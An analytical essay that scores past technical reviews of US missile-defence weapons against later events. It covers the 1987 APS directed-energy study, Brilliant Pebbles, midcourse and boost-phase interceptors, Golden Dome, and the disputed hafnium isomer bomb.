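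In Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987), *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*, the two sides argued over ten points. Their quarrel about the excimer laser shows how much a performance gap depends on the assumed requirement. Both sides used the same basic formula:

energy at the laser = energy per unit area × area of the spot × transmission loss

Canavan used 5 kilojoules per square centimetre, a spot with a radius of 10 cm and a loss factor of four. The energy is then 5 × π × 10² × 4, or about 6,300 kilojoules, which Canavan rounded to 6 MJ. Bloembergen and Patel replied that a beam bouncing off mirrors in space could not stay so narrow, and they expected a spot 10 to 20 times larger in area. A radius of 40 cm makes the area 16 times larger and raises the energy to about 100 MJ.

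Bloembergen and Patel gave the more realistic account of the optics, though their side's explanation had changed. In June, Patel told *Physics Today* that Canavan had misapplied a calculation meant for X-rays, but by November they were defending the report by citing the size of the spot. Even Canavan's figure of 6 MJ was 600 times what the best excimer laser had produced, so correcting the report in his favour would have reduced the gap from four orders of magnitude to nearly three.

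The argument over free electron lasers was largely about how many there would be. The panel's figure of 1 GW was for a single ground-based laser that could handle the whole attack. Canavan proposed many lasers of about 4 MW each, and the programme office agreed that one laser need not do everything. Bloembergen and Patel answered that 50 small lasers on the ground would still need about the same total power after losses on the longer path. The lasers would also need relay mirrors and spare sites for cloudy days. The programme's own designers had already rejected that arrangement.

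The panel conceded some points. Its report had put the power supply for a neutral particle beam at 1 GW, while Canavan put it at about 80 MW. The panel settled on 200 MW, within a range of 100 to 1,000 MW, and reworded its conclusion. It had also estimated that each satellite would need 100 to 700 kW for routine operations. After the programme office gave a figure of about 50 kW, the panel referred instead to a need in the 100 kW range, but it maintained that even tens of kilowatts would require a nuclear reactor because solar panels are easy to attack.

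Wood and Canavan thought it suspicious that every error they found in the APS report made missile defence look harder, because some accidental mistakes should have made it look easier. That was a fair test, but they had chosen which errors to report, and they had a stake in the programme. The physicist Robert Park noted in *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics* that the only technical challenge came from these two SDI scientists. Many of the disagreements also arose because the panel planned for future Soviet missiles with shielding and decoys, which was reasonable for a defence that would take many years to build.

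### Where did the decade come from?

The programme office made a better criticism when it said the report contained no analysis to justify its timeline of "a decade or more". The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* made the same complaint. Even Avizonis, a member of the panel, called a ten-year figure a "tremendous" overgeneralisation in a newspaper interview. Avizonis said that the components were at different stages, so some might take longer and others much less time, and that the panel had not tried to work this out in detail. The panel's method could show how far a laser fell short of what was needed, but it included no estimate of how fast laser power was growing.

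Still, the estimate was not unusual. Fletcher's panel had allowed ten to twenty years for the critical problems, and Wood and Canavan said the decade-long timescales did not surprise people in the field. But Wood and Canavan also thought the chances of achieving an effective missile defence within the next decade at moderate cost were "quite reasonable". The programme office called the physicists' panel "unduly pessimistic" about having the technologies ready for a full-scale development decision in the 1990s.

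The APS made the dispute worse by adding politics. The day after the society released the report, its governing council adopted a statement opposing any early commitment to deploy SDI components, and printed it beneath a summary of the panel's findings. In *The APS Council and the DEW study* (Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues, 1987), 14 people from the study group objected because they did not want readers to associate them with views on matters they had not studied. Val Fitch, the society's president, conceded that it might have been better for the council not to restate the findings.

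### What happened to the beams

The X-ray laser was the least developed of the leading ideas. A nuclear explosion would power the device and destroy it as it fired. Press reports had claimed that faulty instruments spoiled a test's results. Congress's auditors, in the GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), found that the Department of Energy had reconfigured its test equipment and saw no need to delay the latest test. The APS panel accepted that the laser effect was real but said nobody had shown that it could make a useful weapon. Nobody has shown it since, and the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

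Free electron lasers never came close to the required power. After the Army gave up on them in the early 1990s, the Navy supported work on a smaller one to defend ships. The Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia reached about 14 kW of average power in 2006. That was more than the 2 kW the Army's graders quoted in their review of STAR21, but only about 1/70,000 of the required 1 GW. The Navy later turned to solid-state lasers. Excimer lasers didn't lead to a weapon either.

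The programme office had been especially hopeful about neutral particle beams. In 1987 it called the step from an accelerator of 5 million electronvolts to much higher energies a "modest extrapolation". Two years later a rocket carried a small accelerator into space, where it fired a beam of about 1 million electronvolts. The test worked, but a weapon needed a few hundred times that energy and much more current. The Pentagon proposed a new test in 2019, this one in orbit, and shelved it within months.

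Chemical lasers got further. Alpha, a hydrogen fluoride laser designed for space, reached the megawatt range on the ground in 1991. The project to put such a laser into orbit ended in the early 2000s without a launch.

The iodine laser was the biggest surprise. In 1987 the panel had put its power at 5 kW, at least five orders of magnitude short of what a weapon would need. Yet the Air Force chose it in 1996 for the Airborne Laser, a converted Boeing 747, and engineers raised its power to roughly 1 MW, about 200 times the 1987 figure. In February 2010 the aircraft destroyed a short-range ballistic missile off California while the missile's engines were still burning.

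The Airborne Laser showed that a laser could destroy a boosting missile, but only at limited range. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Congress that the aircraft would have to fly inside Iran to hit missiles launched from there, and that a practical weapon would need a laser 20 to 30 times more powerful. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2011, after spending about $5 billion. The engineering worked at the demonstrated range, but the weapon was not useful because an enemy could shoot down a slow, unarmed airliner before it got close enough to hit a missile.

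### The lasers that entered service

Most laser weapons now in use run on electricity. These include solid-state lasers, which make light in a solid material, and fibre lasers, in which that material is a thin glass fibre. They need no toxic fuel and can fire as long as they have power and cooling. Neither type is among the main laser candidates in the APS panel's report.

In 2009 Northrop Grumman passed 100 kW with a solid-state laser in the laboratory. The US Navy put a 30 kW weapon built from fibre lasers on the USS Ponce in 2014, and later fitted a 60 kW laser called HELIOS to a destroyer. In 2022 Lockheed Martin delivered a 300 kW laser to the Pentagon. Israel said its forces used lasers to shoot down Hezbollah drones in 2024. In December 2025 its military received the first operational Iron Beam, a laser of about 100 kW for use against drones, rockets and mortar shells. Britain has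 ordered DragonFire lasers for its destroyers, with the first due in 2027.

These weapons succeed because their task is much easier. A small drone has a thin skin and may be only 2 km away. The area a focused beam covers grows with the square of the distance, so at 2,000 km a beam from the same mirror would cover roughly a million times the area it covers at 2 km. A drone also costs far less than a ballistic missile, which makes a low cost per shot valuable.

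Measured against the 1987 requirement, even 300 kW is not enough. The simple ratio to 20 MW is about 67, but that is unfair to modern lasers because shorter wavelengths spread less. Canavan had made this point in the debate with the panel. For equally good beams,

brightness ∝ power × (mirror diameter)² ÷ (wavelength)²

A chemical laser of the kind Canavan described would have 20 MW of power, a 10-metre mirror and a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres. A fibre laser works at about 1.07 micrometres, so to match it with the same mirror it would need 20 × (1.07 ÷ 2.7)², or about 3 MW. The gap has narrowed since 1987, but the 300 kW laser is still about ten times too weak, and it would also have to be put into orbit with a 10-metre mirror.

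### The marks

Applying the scoring rule to claims from both sides gives these results:

| Claim | What had happened by December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Carter, 1984: a near-perfect defence is too remote to guide policy | No country has one | Right |
| Fletcher's panel, 1984: researchers could demonstrate a megawatt-class visible laser on the ground by 1990 | They did not | Wrong endorsement on timing |
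| APS panel, 1987: every beam weapon needs large improvements before it can stop long-range missiles | No beam weapon can stop them | Right on engineering |
| APS panel, 1987: an informed decision needs a decade or more of research | Nobody had enough evidence to approve such a weapon by 1997 | Right on timing |
| APS panel, 1987: the survival of satellites in a beam-weapon system is highly questionable | Nobody has deployed such a system | Open on usefulness |
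| Programme office, 1987: the technologies can be ready for a full-scale development decision in the 1990s | They were not | Wrong endorsement on timing |

The APS panel's mark for timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because "a decade or more" has no upper limit and only unexpectedly fast progress could have proved it wrong. The programme also lost much of its purpose and money when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so the decade of intensive research never fully happened. The programme office and Fletcher's panel, whose forecasts assumed continued support, can offer the same excuse. But the APS panel's verdict did set it apart from people who expected much faster progress, and its caution was justified on the main question.

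The panel's ranking of the lasers is harder to defend. The panel reported that experts saw free electron and excimer lasers as more attractive than chemical lasers, partly because their shorter wavelengths suited long distances. The argument was sensible, but neither type could reach useful power. The ranking was wrong as a guide to which lasers would become working weapons of any kind. It is still open for the job the panel was asked about, since no laser has done that job. The panel also left out fibre lasers, which is more forgivable because it was asked to judge weapons with ranges of thousands of kilometres.

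Carter's warning about changing front runners therefore proved more useful than the ranking. The size of the gap did not predict which technology would improve fastest. Fluoride chemical lasers needed to improve by a factor of 20 and never did, while the iodine laser improved by a factor of about 200. Fibre lasers produced around a watt or less in the late 1980s and would have looked hopeless in the panel's comparison. They improved largely because telecommunications companies and manufacturers paid for better fibres, diodes and cutting tools for reasons unrelated to missile defence.

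## Have the reviews of missile interceptors held up?

Most outside reviewers since 1990 have doubted that rockets can reliably stop intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). No test so far has proved them wrong, but none has fully confirmed their doubts, because nobody has tried an interceptor under anything like the conditions of a nuclear attack. Their objection about cost has weakened, since launching a satellite is now far cheaper than reviewers assumed in 2012, but missiles still burn out within a few minutes and can still carry decoys.

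An interceptor is a rocket that carries a kill vehicle, a small homing craft that destroys its target by running into it. An interceptor can attack a missile during the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes for current ICBMs, or during midcourse, when the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Interceptors have hit warheads in space in tests, so interception is physically possible. The reviewers disagreed with promoters about the engineering and about what would happen once the opponent reacted.

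### Brilliant Pebbles

In the late 1980s, SDI's managers turned from beam weapons to rockets in orbit. They favoured Brilliant Pebbles, a design for thousands of small satellites, each carrying a sensor and a kill vehicle. A pebble could spot a rising missile and ram it without a second set of satellites to point it at the target. The first phase of the planned defence included 4,600 pebbles.

Two supporters, Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, made the case for the pebbles in *Nature* in 1990. Canavan had attacked the APS beam-weapon study, and Teller had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb. They asked how many pebbles it would take to stop the Soviet Union's SS-18 missiles, and concluded that the system would be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that the Soviet Union would spend more on each extra missile than the United States would spend to counter it. They thought the system deserved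 a $1 billion trial with 100 pebbles.

Their key assumption was that the pebbles would have about 600 seconds to reach each missile. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) calculated that the SS-18 burns for only 245 to 264 seconds, based on a Russian space rocket that uses the same first two stages. During the rest of the 600 seconds, the missile's top section, known as the bus, would be releasing up to ten warheads and any decoys. A pebble that arrived after 595 seconds could hit the bus and still be too late to stop nine of the ten warheads.

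The physicist Richard Garwin replied in *Nature* that the Soviet Union already had faster-burning missiles. He estimated that one of them, the SS-25, burned for 180 seconds, and Russian data later showed that it burned for 186. He also argued that a missile only 5% heavier could burn out in 100 seconds. In the same year, a study from Lawrence Livermore, the weapons laboratory where Brilliant Pebbles began, found that an enemy who attacked undefended pebbles with small rockets from the ground would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1. Congress's auditors said in the title of a 1992 report that estimates of the system's effectiveness were "Based on Many Unproved Assumptions". The government cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993.

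### How many interceptors does a constellation need?

Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so most of them are too far away to help when a missile takes off. Lair and colleagues reused Canavan and Teller's method to estimate how many the United States would need for Golden Dome, the missile defence that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. The calculation has four steps:

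1. Take the time from the missile's launch until it is too late to hit it, and subtract the delay before the interceptor fires.
2. Multiply what is left by the interceptor's speed. This gives its reach.
3. Work out how many circles with that radius would fit into the band of the Earth that the satellites pass over.
4. Multiply by the number of missiles that take off together.

As a formula,

interceptors = missiles × 4πR² sin(L) ÷ π(reach + r)²

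where R is the Earth's radius (6,378 km), L is the northernmost latitude that the satellites must cover, and r is the radius of the missile field.

The table applies this to a single missile at 55.4° north, the latitude of the northernmost silo for Russia's heavy missiles. The interceptor flies at 6 km/s and launches 45 seconds after the missile.

| Time until it is too late | Time left to fly | Reach | Interceptors in orbit per missile |
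|---|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds (Canavan and Teller) | 555 seconds | 3,330 km | 12 |
| 250 seconds (roughly the SS-18's burn) | 205 seconds | 1,230 km | 89 |
| 190 seconds (a typical solid-fuel missile) | 145 seconds | 870 km | 177 |
| 100 seconds (Garwin's fast-burning missile) | 55 seconds | 330 km | 1,230 |

The size of the constellation is inversely proportional to the square of each interceptor's reach. Replacing 600 seconds with 250 therefore multiplies it by (3,330 ÷ 1,230)², or about seven, and the 100-second missile multiplies it by about 100.

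The factor of seven is a little unfair to Canavan and Teller, because an interceptor that hits the bus early enough after the engines stop can still destroy the warheads on board. The Defense Science Board set the useful limit at 100 seconds after burnout, though it noted that most missiles start releasing objects before then. With that extra time, an interceptor can reach 1,830 km, and the constellation is only about three times as large as Canavan and Teller's. But some warheads would get through, and the interceptor would need different sensors to find a bus without a bright exhaust.

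Most of the method's other simplifications favour the defence. Lair and colleagues assume that an interceptor reaches full speed at once and never misses. Their method also uses the average number of interceptors within range, but the actual number will sometimes drop below what is needed. The American Physical Society (APS) study group instead calculated how many interceptors would keep at least one in range at every moment. For a 4 km/s interceptor with 220 seconds to fly, covering latitudes up to 45°, the averaging method gives about 150 interceptors per missile, while the APS group estimated at least 400.

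Even the simple formula produces very large constellations. China has 110 silos in a field near Hami, probably for missiles that burn for about 190 seconds. Lair and colleagues calculate that countering each missile with one interceptor would take a constellation of 27,319, assuming an interceptor speed of 4 km/s and a 30-second delay. Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites.

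### The interceptors in Alaska

After Brilliant Pebbles, the United States concentrated on interceptors launched from ground silos to hit warheads in midcourse. In 1998 the Pentagon's missile-defence office asked a panel under Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, to review its flight-test programmes. The panel focused on engineering management more than physics. It found a "rush to failure" because the programme lacked coherence and a realistic plan, and recommended restructuring it fundamentally.

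Welch's panel turned out to be right. In 2002 President George W. Bush set a 2004 deadline for a working system. To meet it, the Pentagon exempted the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) from the usual rule of testing a weapon before buying it, and installed most of the interceptors before their design had passed an intercept test. There are now 40 in Alaska and four in California. By February 2025 the system had hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, according to the American Physical Society. The Pentagon had also made seven major attempts in 15 years to fix the kill vehicle, and cancelled the last one in 2019 after its cost tripled.

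The test conditions were also easy. Only two of the 20 tests used targets with the range of an ICBM. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When the testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the expected difference into the interceptor.

A real attacker would try to make the warhead and decoys look alike. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon. The kill vehicle's sensor detects the objects about a minute before impact, and they appear only as points of light until the last few seconds.

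This limits what the Pentagon can gain by firing several interceptors at each target. If each one had an independent 55% chance of a hit, in line with the test record, four would destroy a warhead 1 − 0.45⁴, or about 96%, of the time. But if the first interceptor chases a balloon because the system can't tell it from a warhead, the other three will probably do the same. Operators also expect to fire four or five interceptors at each suspicious object, so 44 interceptors would cover only nine to eleven objects, and ten missiles with one good decoy each would present 20 objects.

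In 2012 the National Research Council delivered an independent review that Congress had requested from the National Academies. The reviewers' central assumption was that a practical defence would have to distinguish warheads from the objects around them. They found that the shortcomings of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system limited its effectiveness "against even modestly improved threats". They proposed a redesigned midcourse defence with new interceptors and more high-resolution radars. Operators would fire once, check the result and fire again only if necessary. The Pentagon made smaller improvements instead, so nobody knows whether the redesign would have worked.

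In 2024 the Pentagon's testing office was more positive than the outside reviewers, concluding that GMD could stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures if it had its full set of sensors. That is compatible with the Council's verdict if North Korea's decoys are simple, but outsiders can't tell whether they are. A replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, will carry several kill vehicles, which helps when there are many objects to hit but does not identify which one is the warhead. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reported that motor problems had delayed the new interceptor by 18 months.

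### Can interceptors catch a missile before it releases decoys?

Decoys are the main reason for returning to boost-phase defence, which intercepts a missile while its engines are burning. In 2003, an APS study group examined whether this could work against an ICBM from a country such as North Korea. The group assumed that a liquid-fuel missile would burn for 240 seconds and that the defence would need 65 of those seconds before it could fire. It considered only countermeasures that some country had already put into service, and concluded that boost-phase defence was not feasible. The National Research Council agreed in 2012 and advised the Pentagon to stop spending money on it. It added that interceptors in space would cost at least ten times as much as any alternative.

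North Korea had no ICBM when the APS published its first study in 2003, but it has since tested several. The liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, which gives an interceptor more time than the reviewers had allowed. The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 leaves less time because it burns for only about 170 seconds.

The American Physical Society's 2022 study group, which revised its report in February 2025, asked whether these changes or newer technology had overturned the earlier verdicts. It considered attacks by one missile or by ten, with countermeasures, but left out missiles that carry several warheads, which favours the defence. Interceptors on ships or drones did badly because a missile from North Korea heads north over China, so an interceptor off the coast has to chase it from behind. To protect Boston from a Hwasong-18, the defence would have to hit the missile within 145 seconds of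 launch. The group found no safe place from which even a 5 km/s interceptor could do so if the missile took off from north-western or north-central North Korea.

Satellites avoid that problem but need large numbers. The group's minimum estimates assume that every interceptor works, and leave Alaska and the northern parts of the other states undefended:

| Attack from North Korea | Fire automatically | Allow 30 seconds to decide |
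|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

### Cheaper launches, faster missiles

The assumption that has held up worst is the price of reaching orbit. In 2012 the National Research Council assumed $13 million to $22 million per tonne. The APS group quotes about $1.4 million per tonne for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, 9 to 16 times less. Lair and colleagues use the current list price of the smaller Falcon 9, about $4.2 million per tonne.

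This weakens the Council's cost argument, but the interceptors may now add more to the cost than launches do. Lair and colleagues estimate that the Hami constellation would cost $118 billion if each interceptor cost only $1.3 million, a price they consider unrealistically low. At $10 million each, the total would triple, and launches would make up less than a quarter of it. About a fifth of the satellites would also need replacing every year.

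Estimates of the interceptors' weight, by contrast, have risen. Promoters of Brilliant Pebbles expected about 45 kg, plus a protective shell. Using a method from the physicist David Wright, Lair and colleagues calculate 715 kg for a complete satellite with a 4 km/s interceptor. The APS group was more optimistic and assumed about 600 kg.

The group also estimated that the defence would have to spend about 1,000 times as much as North Korea to counter each missile North Korea added. If cheaper launches and mass production cut the defence's cost by 90%, the ratio would still be about 100 to 1. SpaceX's satellites show that such savings are possible, though the group knew of no Pentagon programme that had achieved them for a whole system.

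The reviewers' predictions about opponents have held up better. These can be checked even if nobody builds the defence, because opponents choose their missiles years in advance. Carter and Garwin both warned of shorter burns, and Russia later reportedly designed the Topol-M, the successor to the SS-25, to burn much faster. North Korea's move to solid fuel quadrupled the minimum constellation needed to defend against a single missile. In 2017 Russia tested a design that gives each warhead its own small engine, so that one hit on a bus can no longer destroy several warheads.

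These changes don't prove that opponents were reacting to interceptors, since solid-fuel missiles are also easier to move and quicker to launch, which is reason enough to build them. Garwin's 100-second ICBM is still hypothetical. But reviewers have to consider what opponents are able to do, whatever their motive. Canavan and Teller's calculation didn't account for missiles already in service, as Garwin pointed out.

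Under the scoring rule, most of the verdicts stay open:

| Verdict | Later record | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Canavan and Teller, 1990: Brilliant Pebbles would be cost-effective at the margin | Cancelled in 1993; the 600 seconds were too generous | Open on usefulness |
| Welch panel, 1998: the programme was rushing to failure | Nine misses in 20 tests and repeated repairs | Right on engineering |
| APS, 2003: boost-phase defence is not feasible | No country has built one | Open on engineering |
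| National Research Council, 2012: boost-phase defence is not practical or cost-effective | No country has built one; launch costs have fallen | Open on engineering and usefulness |
| National Research Council, 2012: GMD is weak against modestly improved threats | No known test against realistic decoys | Open on usefulness |
| APS, 2022: US defences will probably stay weak against North Korea for 15 years | The period has not ended | Open on usefulness |

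Only Welch's panel made a claim that ordinary tests could settle. Settling the other reviews' claims would take a war or a much harder test than the Pentagon has been willing to run. Each GMD test costs $200 million to $300 million, and a public failure would weaken the system as a deterrent.

### Golden Dome

Trump's order called for a defence against missiles of every kind from any country, including Russia and China, and required it to include interceptors in space. Its supporters have a better technical case than SDI's did. Intercepting a warhead by colliding with it was new in the 1980s, but even Wright, a critic, accepts in Scientific American's *What’s the Plan for ‘Golden Dome’?* that interceptors now do it "a pretty high percentage of the time" under good circumstances. Starlink has shown that a company can build and run thousands of satellites. Stone (2026), in *A response to the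 opponents of space-based interceptors in Golden Dome*, argues that the threat is no longer hypothetical and that the country may finally have both the technology and the political will.

Lockheed Martin's *Extending the Shield Upward* stresses the familiar advantage of intercepting a missile in its boost phase, which is that one hit can destroy every warhead before the missile releases any decoys. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, though, because it hopes to sell the interceptors.

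Other supporters want a smaller defence, against North Korea, an accidental launch or a limited strike meant to intimidate. This would take fewer interceptors. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimates that 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within range of any point on Earth, according to Scoles, in *How Golden Dome’s space-based missile interceptors would work*. That is enough for one missile. For ten missiles at nearly the same time, the Congressional Budget Office modelled 7,800 satellites, with two interceptors for each target. With one interceptor for each target, the number would fall to 3,900, close to the APS group's 4,000 for ten Hwasong-15s, although the two estimates are probably based on different assumptions about timing.

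Lamb and Grego (2026) reply in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that even the limited version is too hard. In their account, the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years without showing that it could stop a single ICBM in realistic conditions. They don't expect it to be able to stop a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They also expect "limited" attacks to be large, because North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 ICBMs with several warheads each, and one Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads in total.

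Lamb and Grego led the APS study group, so their article is not an independent verdict. They have also tended to quote the harder cases. In *Golden Dome*, an earlier assessment, Lamb and Grego (2025) put the requirement for ten solid-fuel missiles at about 40,000 interceptors. That is close to their group's estimate with 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, and more than twice its estimate for automatic firing. But the main obstacle they describe applies whichever figure is right, because a defence that stopped 85% of 20 nuclear missiles would still let three through.

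According to Lamb and Grego, the programme's leaders have said they will start with the limited aim of defending against a strike on the country's leadership or an attack by an emerging missile power. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the $185 billion programme, told Congress that the Pentagon would not produce the space layer if it proved not to be "affordable and scalable", as Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reports. The Pentagon has not published how many interceptors it plans.

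Work on Golden Dome has so far been mostly preparation. The Pentagon has chosen 12 companies to develop space interceptors (Inkstick, *Is Trump's Golden Dome Missile Defense System a Pipe Dream?*). SpaceX and Northrop Grumman completed ground tests in August 2026 (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*). The programme's first large tests checked its software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*). Lockheed Martin plans to test an interceptor in orbit by 2028.

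Politics may end Golden Dome before the engineering questions are settled, as happened to Brilliant Pebbles. Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, lists its expected price of $1 trillion, partisan disputes and its close association with Trump among the dangers to the programme. In early December, Representative Sarah Elfreth, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said Golden Dome was more of a priority for the administration than for the committee's members.

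China may have been first to test a missile interceptor in orbit. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) describes reports that in October 2026 a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired a weapon at a missile launched from Earth. Nobody outside China seems to know whether it hit. A hit would show that a satellite can intercept one missile when its operators know the launch is coming, which is much easier than stopping ten without warning. The weapon might also be able to attack American interceptors in orbit.

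It is too early to say whether the verdict that Golden Dome is infeasible is right, for either the limited defence or the full one. In May 2025 Trump promised the system within three years, so his deadline can be checked in 2028. A successful orbital test by then would be some evidence that the engineering can work. To test whether the system would be useful, the Pentagon would have to try to intercept several fast-burning missiles at once, without telling the defenders when they were coming.

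## How did reviewers handle weapons based on disputed effects?

Reviewers of lasers and interceptors accepted that the basic physics worked. A few other proposals relied on effects whose existence was disputed. The best-documented case is the "hafnium bomb". Reviewers rejected the evidence for it in 1999 and again in 2002, and the published experiments by independent groups support their judgment. The Pentagon kept funding it until Congress intervened in 2004.

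### The energy in a hafnium nucleus

A nuclear isomer is an atomic nucleus that holds extra energy and releases it slowly. Most nuclei with extra energy shed it almost at once as gamma rays, but an isomer can't easily do that because its shape or spin would have to change a great deal. The isomer hafnium-178m2 has a half-life of 31 years, and each nucleus releases about 2.45 million electronvolts (MeV) as it decays. Weinberger (2004), in *Scary Things Come in Small Packages*, compares it to an inflated balloon with a slow leak. A bomb would need a way to release the energy all at once.

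A gram of the pure isomer contains about 3.4 × 10²¹ nuclei, which together store about 1.3 billion joules, equal to roughly 300 kg of TNT. *Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers* (Hazi, 2006) gives a similar estimate of more than 200 kg.

Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, had been looking since the late 1970s for a way to trigger nuclear isomers to release their stored energy. The Strategic Defense Initiative funded his work for some years. He had helped show that radiation can trigger an isomer of tantalum, but triggering it takes more energy than the isomer releases. In 1998 the Dallas group put less than a microgram of a hafnium isomer on an upturned foam cup and aimed a second-hand dental X-ray machine at it.

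The group's paper, published in January 1999, reported that the X-rays had sped up the decay. According to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004), gamma-ray counts rose by a few percent at two energies, less than three standard deviations above the background. Other physicists soon pointed out that for this to happen, nuclei would have to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than theory allowed. They left open a small chance that the atom's electrons were somehow helping.

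### Two reviews, one verdict

Zimmerman, the arms-control official behind JASON's review, first heard about the hafnium bomb from defence intelligence officials. They said Russia was probably far ahead, citing in part a large, expensive Russian site whose purpose nobody knew. In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, he recalls a Pentagon estimate that a five-pound hafnium grenade could explode with the force of two kilotons of TNT. Five pounds of pure hafnium isomer contains only about 0.7 kilotons of energy, so even a perfect grenade would have produced just over a third of the estimated yield.

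Zimmerman thought the idea was nonsense but worried about repeating the Navy's mistake of 1939, when it dismissed Enrico Fermi's warning about uranium. So he asked JASON whether Collins had demonstrated faster decay and whether the proposed mechanism agreed with known physics. He also asked whether anyone was likely to produce useful quantities of the isomer, or trigger many nuclei at nearly the same moment, within 20 years. By his account, JASON answered no to every question.

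The review lasted one day. The reviewers, led by the nuclear theorist Steven Koonin, read the paper and heard from two of its authors, but not from Collins. They judged the result implausible and the experiment "inconclusive, at best", and suggested a proper test with a much stronger X-ray source.

They also considered what would happen if the effect were real. Soldiers would need so much shielding from the isomer's natural radiation that the bomb could not be small. The radiation would also set off the reaction too early, and the material would blow apart before most of it had released its energy. Koonin told Weinberger that it would work very well as a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material.

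In 2002 the Pentagon asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre it funds, for a second opinion. The reviewers read hundreds of papers, including those by Collins, and concluded that the 1999 paper "was flawed and should not have passed peer review". They supported basic research on isomers but advised against pushing it towards weapons. Their review was far more thorough than JASON's and came from an organisation much closer to the Pentagon, but it reached the same verdict on the experiment.

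### Attempts to reproduce the effect

A team from three government laboratories, Argonne, Livermore and Los Alamos, followed JASON's suggestion. The Argonne X-ray source was about 100,000 times more intense than the dental machine, so a real effect should have been obvious. The team used X-rays of many energies at once because Collins had not said which energy triggered the decay. In 2001 the team reported no change in the decay.

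Collins replied that later experiments in Dallas had put the right X-ray energy below 20,000 electronvolts (20 keV), and that aluminium in the Argonne target had blocked such X-rays. The team tested this objection in a second experiment, described by Ahmad, Banar and colleagues in *Search for X-ray-induced Decay of the 31-year Isomer of 178Hf*. The team removed the aluminium, plated the hafnium onto beryllium and extended the search down to 4 keV, but again found no effect. Hazi reports that any effect had to be more than 100,000 times weaker than Collins had claimed.

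Collins then said that the new target held too little isomer and that the detectors were "blind" to the relevant gamma rays. His own group, working at a large X-ray source in Japan, reported a stronger signal near 10 keV. But a Russian theorist calculated that the group's proposed mechanism was many orders of magnitude too weak. James Carroll, who had worked on the original experiment, left the group and found nothing in several experiments with new collaborators.

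Others still supported the claim. The contractor SRS Technologies told the Pentagon that it had been directly involved in demonstrating triggering, but its lead scientist, Hill Roberts, had co-authored the 1999 paper. In a 2006 email posted in Fourmilab's *Imaginary Weapons*, Collins wrote that his group had run control experiments and that independent but secret experiments had completely reproduced its results. Nobody outside can check the secret experiments, so they can't count for much against published failures to reproduce the effect.

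### Planning production first

At the end of 2002, after both reviews and both Argonne experiments, DARPA set up the Hafnium Isomer Production Panel to work out how to make the isomer in bulk. DARPA budgeted $30 million over two years for its isomer programme.

Producing the isomer would also have been dauntingly hard. Researchers had obtained their micrograms from used accelerator parts. Weinberger (2008), in *Scary Things That Don't Exist*, put the cost at $1 billion a gram, or more than $2 trillion for the isomer in a five-pound grenade. A new accelerator might have lowered the price, but the isomer would still have had to be separated from ordinary hafnium-178. The two differ in mass by about one part in 70,000, a far smaller difference than that between the uranium isotopes that bomb-makers separate.

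Collins spoke at the panel's first meeting in May 2003. One member, the physicist William Herrmannsfeldt, begged the chairman to invite someone from the Argonne team as well. The chairman refused because it would be "too disruptive". In August, Herrmannsfeldt and four other members signed a letter asking for an urgent independent review of the evidence for triggering before the panel went any further. Koonin and Zimmerman also signed it, but DARPA did not order the review.

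Herrmannsfeldt then showed that the scheme would fail even if Collins's numbers were right. Collins's data from Japan implied that about one in every 600 suitable X-ray absorptions triggered a decay. At roughly 10 keV each, 600 absorptions take about 6 MeV, but the decay releases only 2.45 MeV. For a more realistic target that was half isomer, Herrmannsfeldt calculated that each decay would require 16 MeV of X-rays. A steady power source would therefore use over six times as much energy as it produced.

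Only a chain reaction, in which gamma rays from one decay trigger the next, could overcome this objection. Herrmannsfeldt calculated that such a reaction was impossible because electrons in the material would absorb too much of the gamma rays' energy.

### The end of the money

Weinberger's March 2004 article for the *Washington Post* drew wide attention to the project. DARPA had asked Congress for $4 million for the following year, and the House and Senate armed services committees both refused to authorise it. The House committee said that "distinguished scientists" had failed to replicate the experiment, according to AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research*. It was particularly sceptical of research into production "before triggering is shown to be possible". The Senate committee was milder and wanted a smaller programme of fundamental research.

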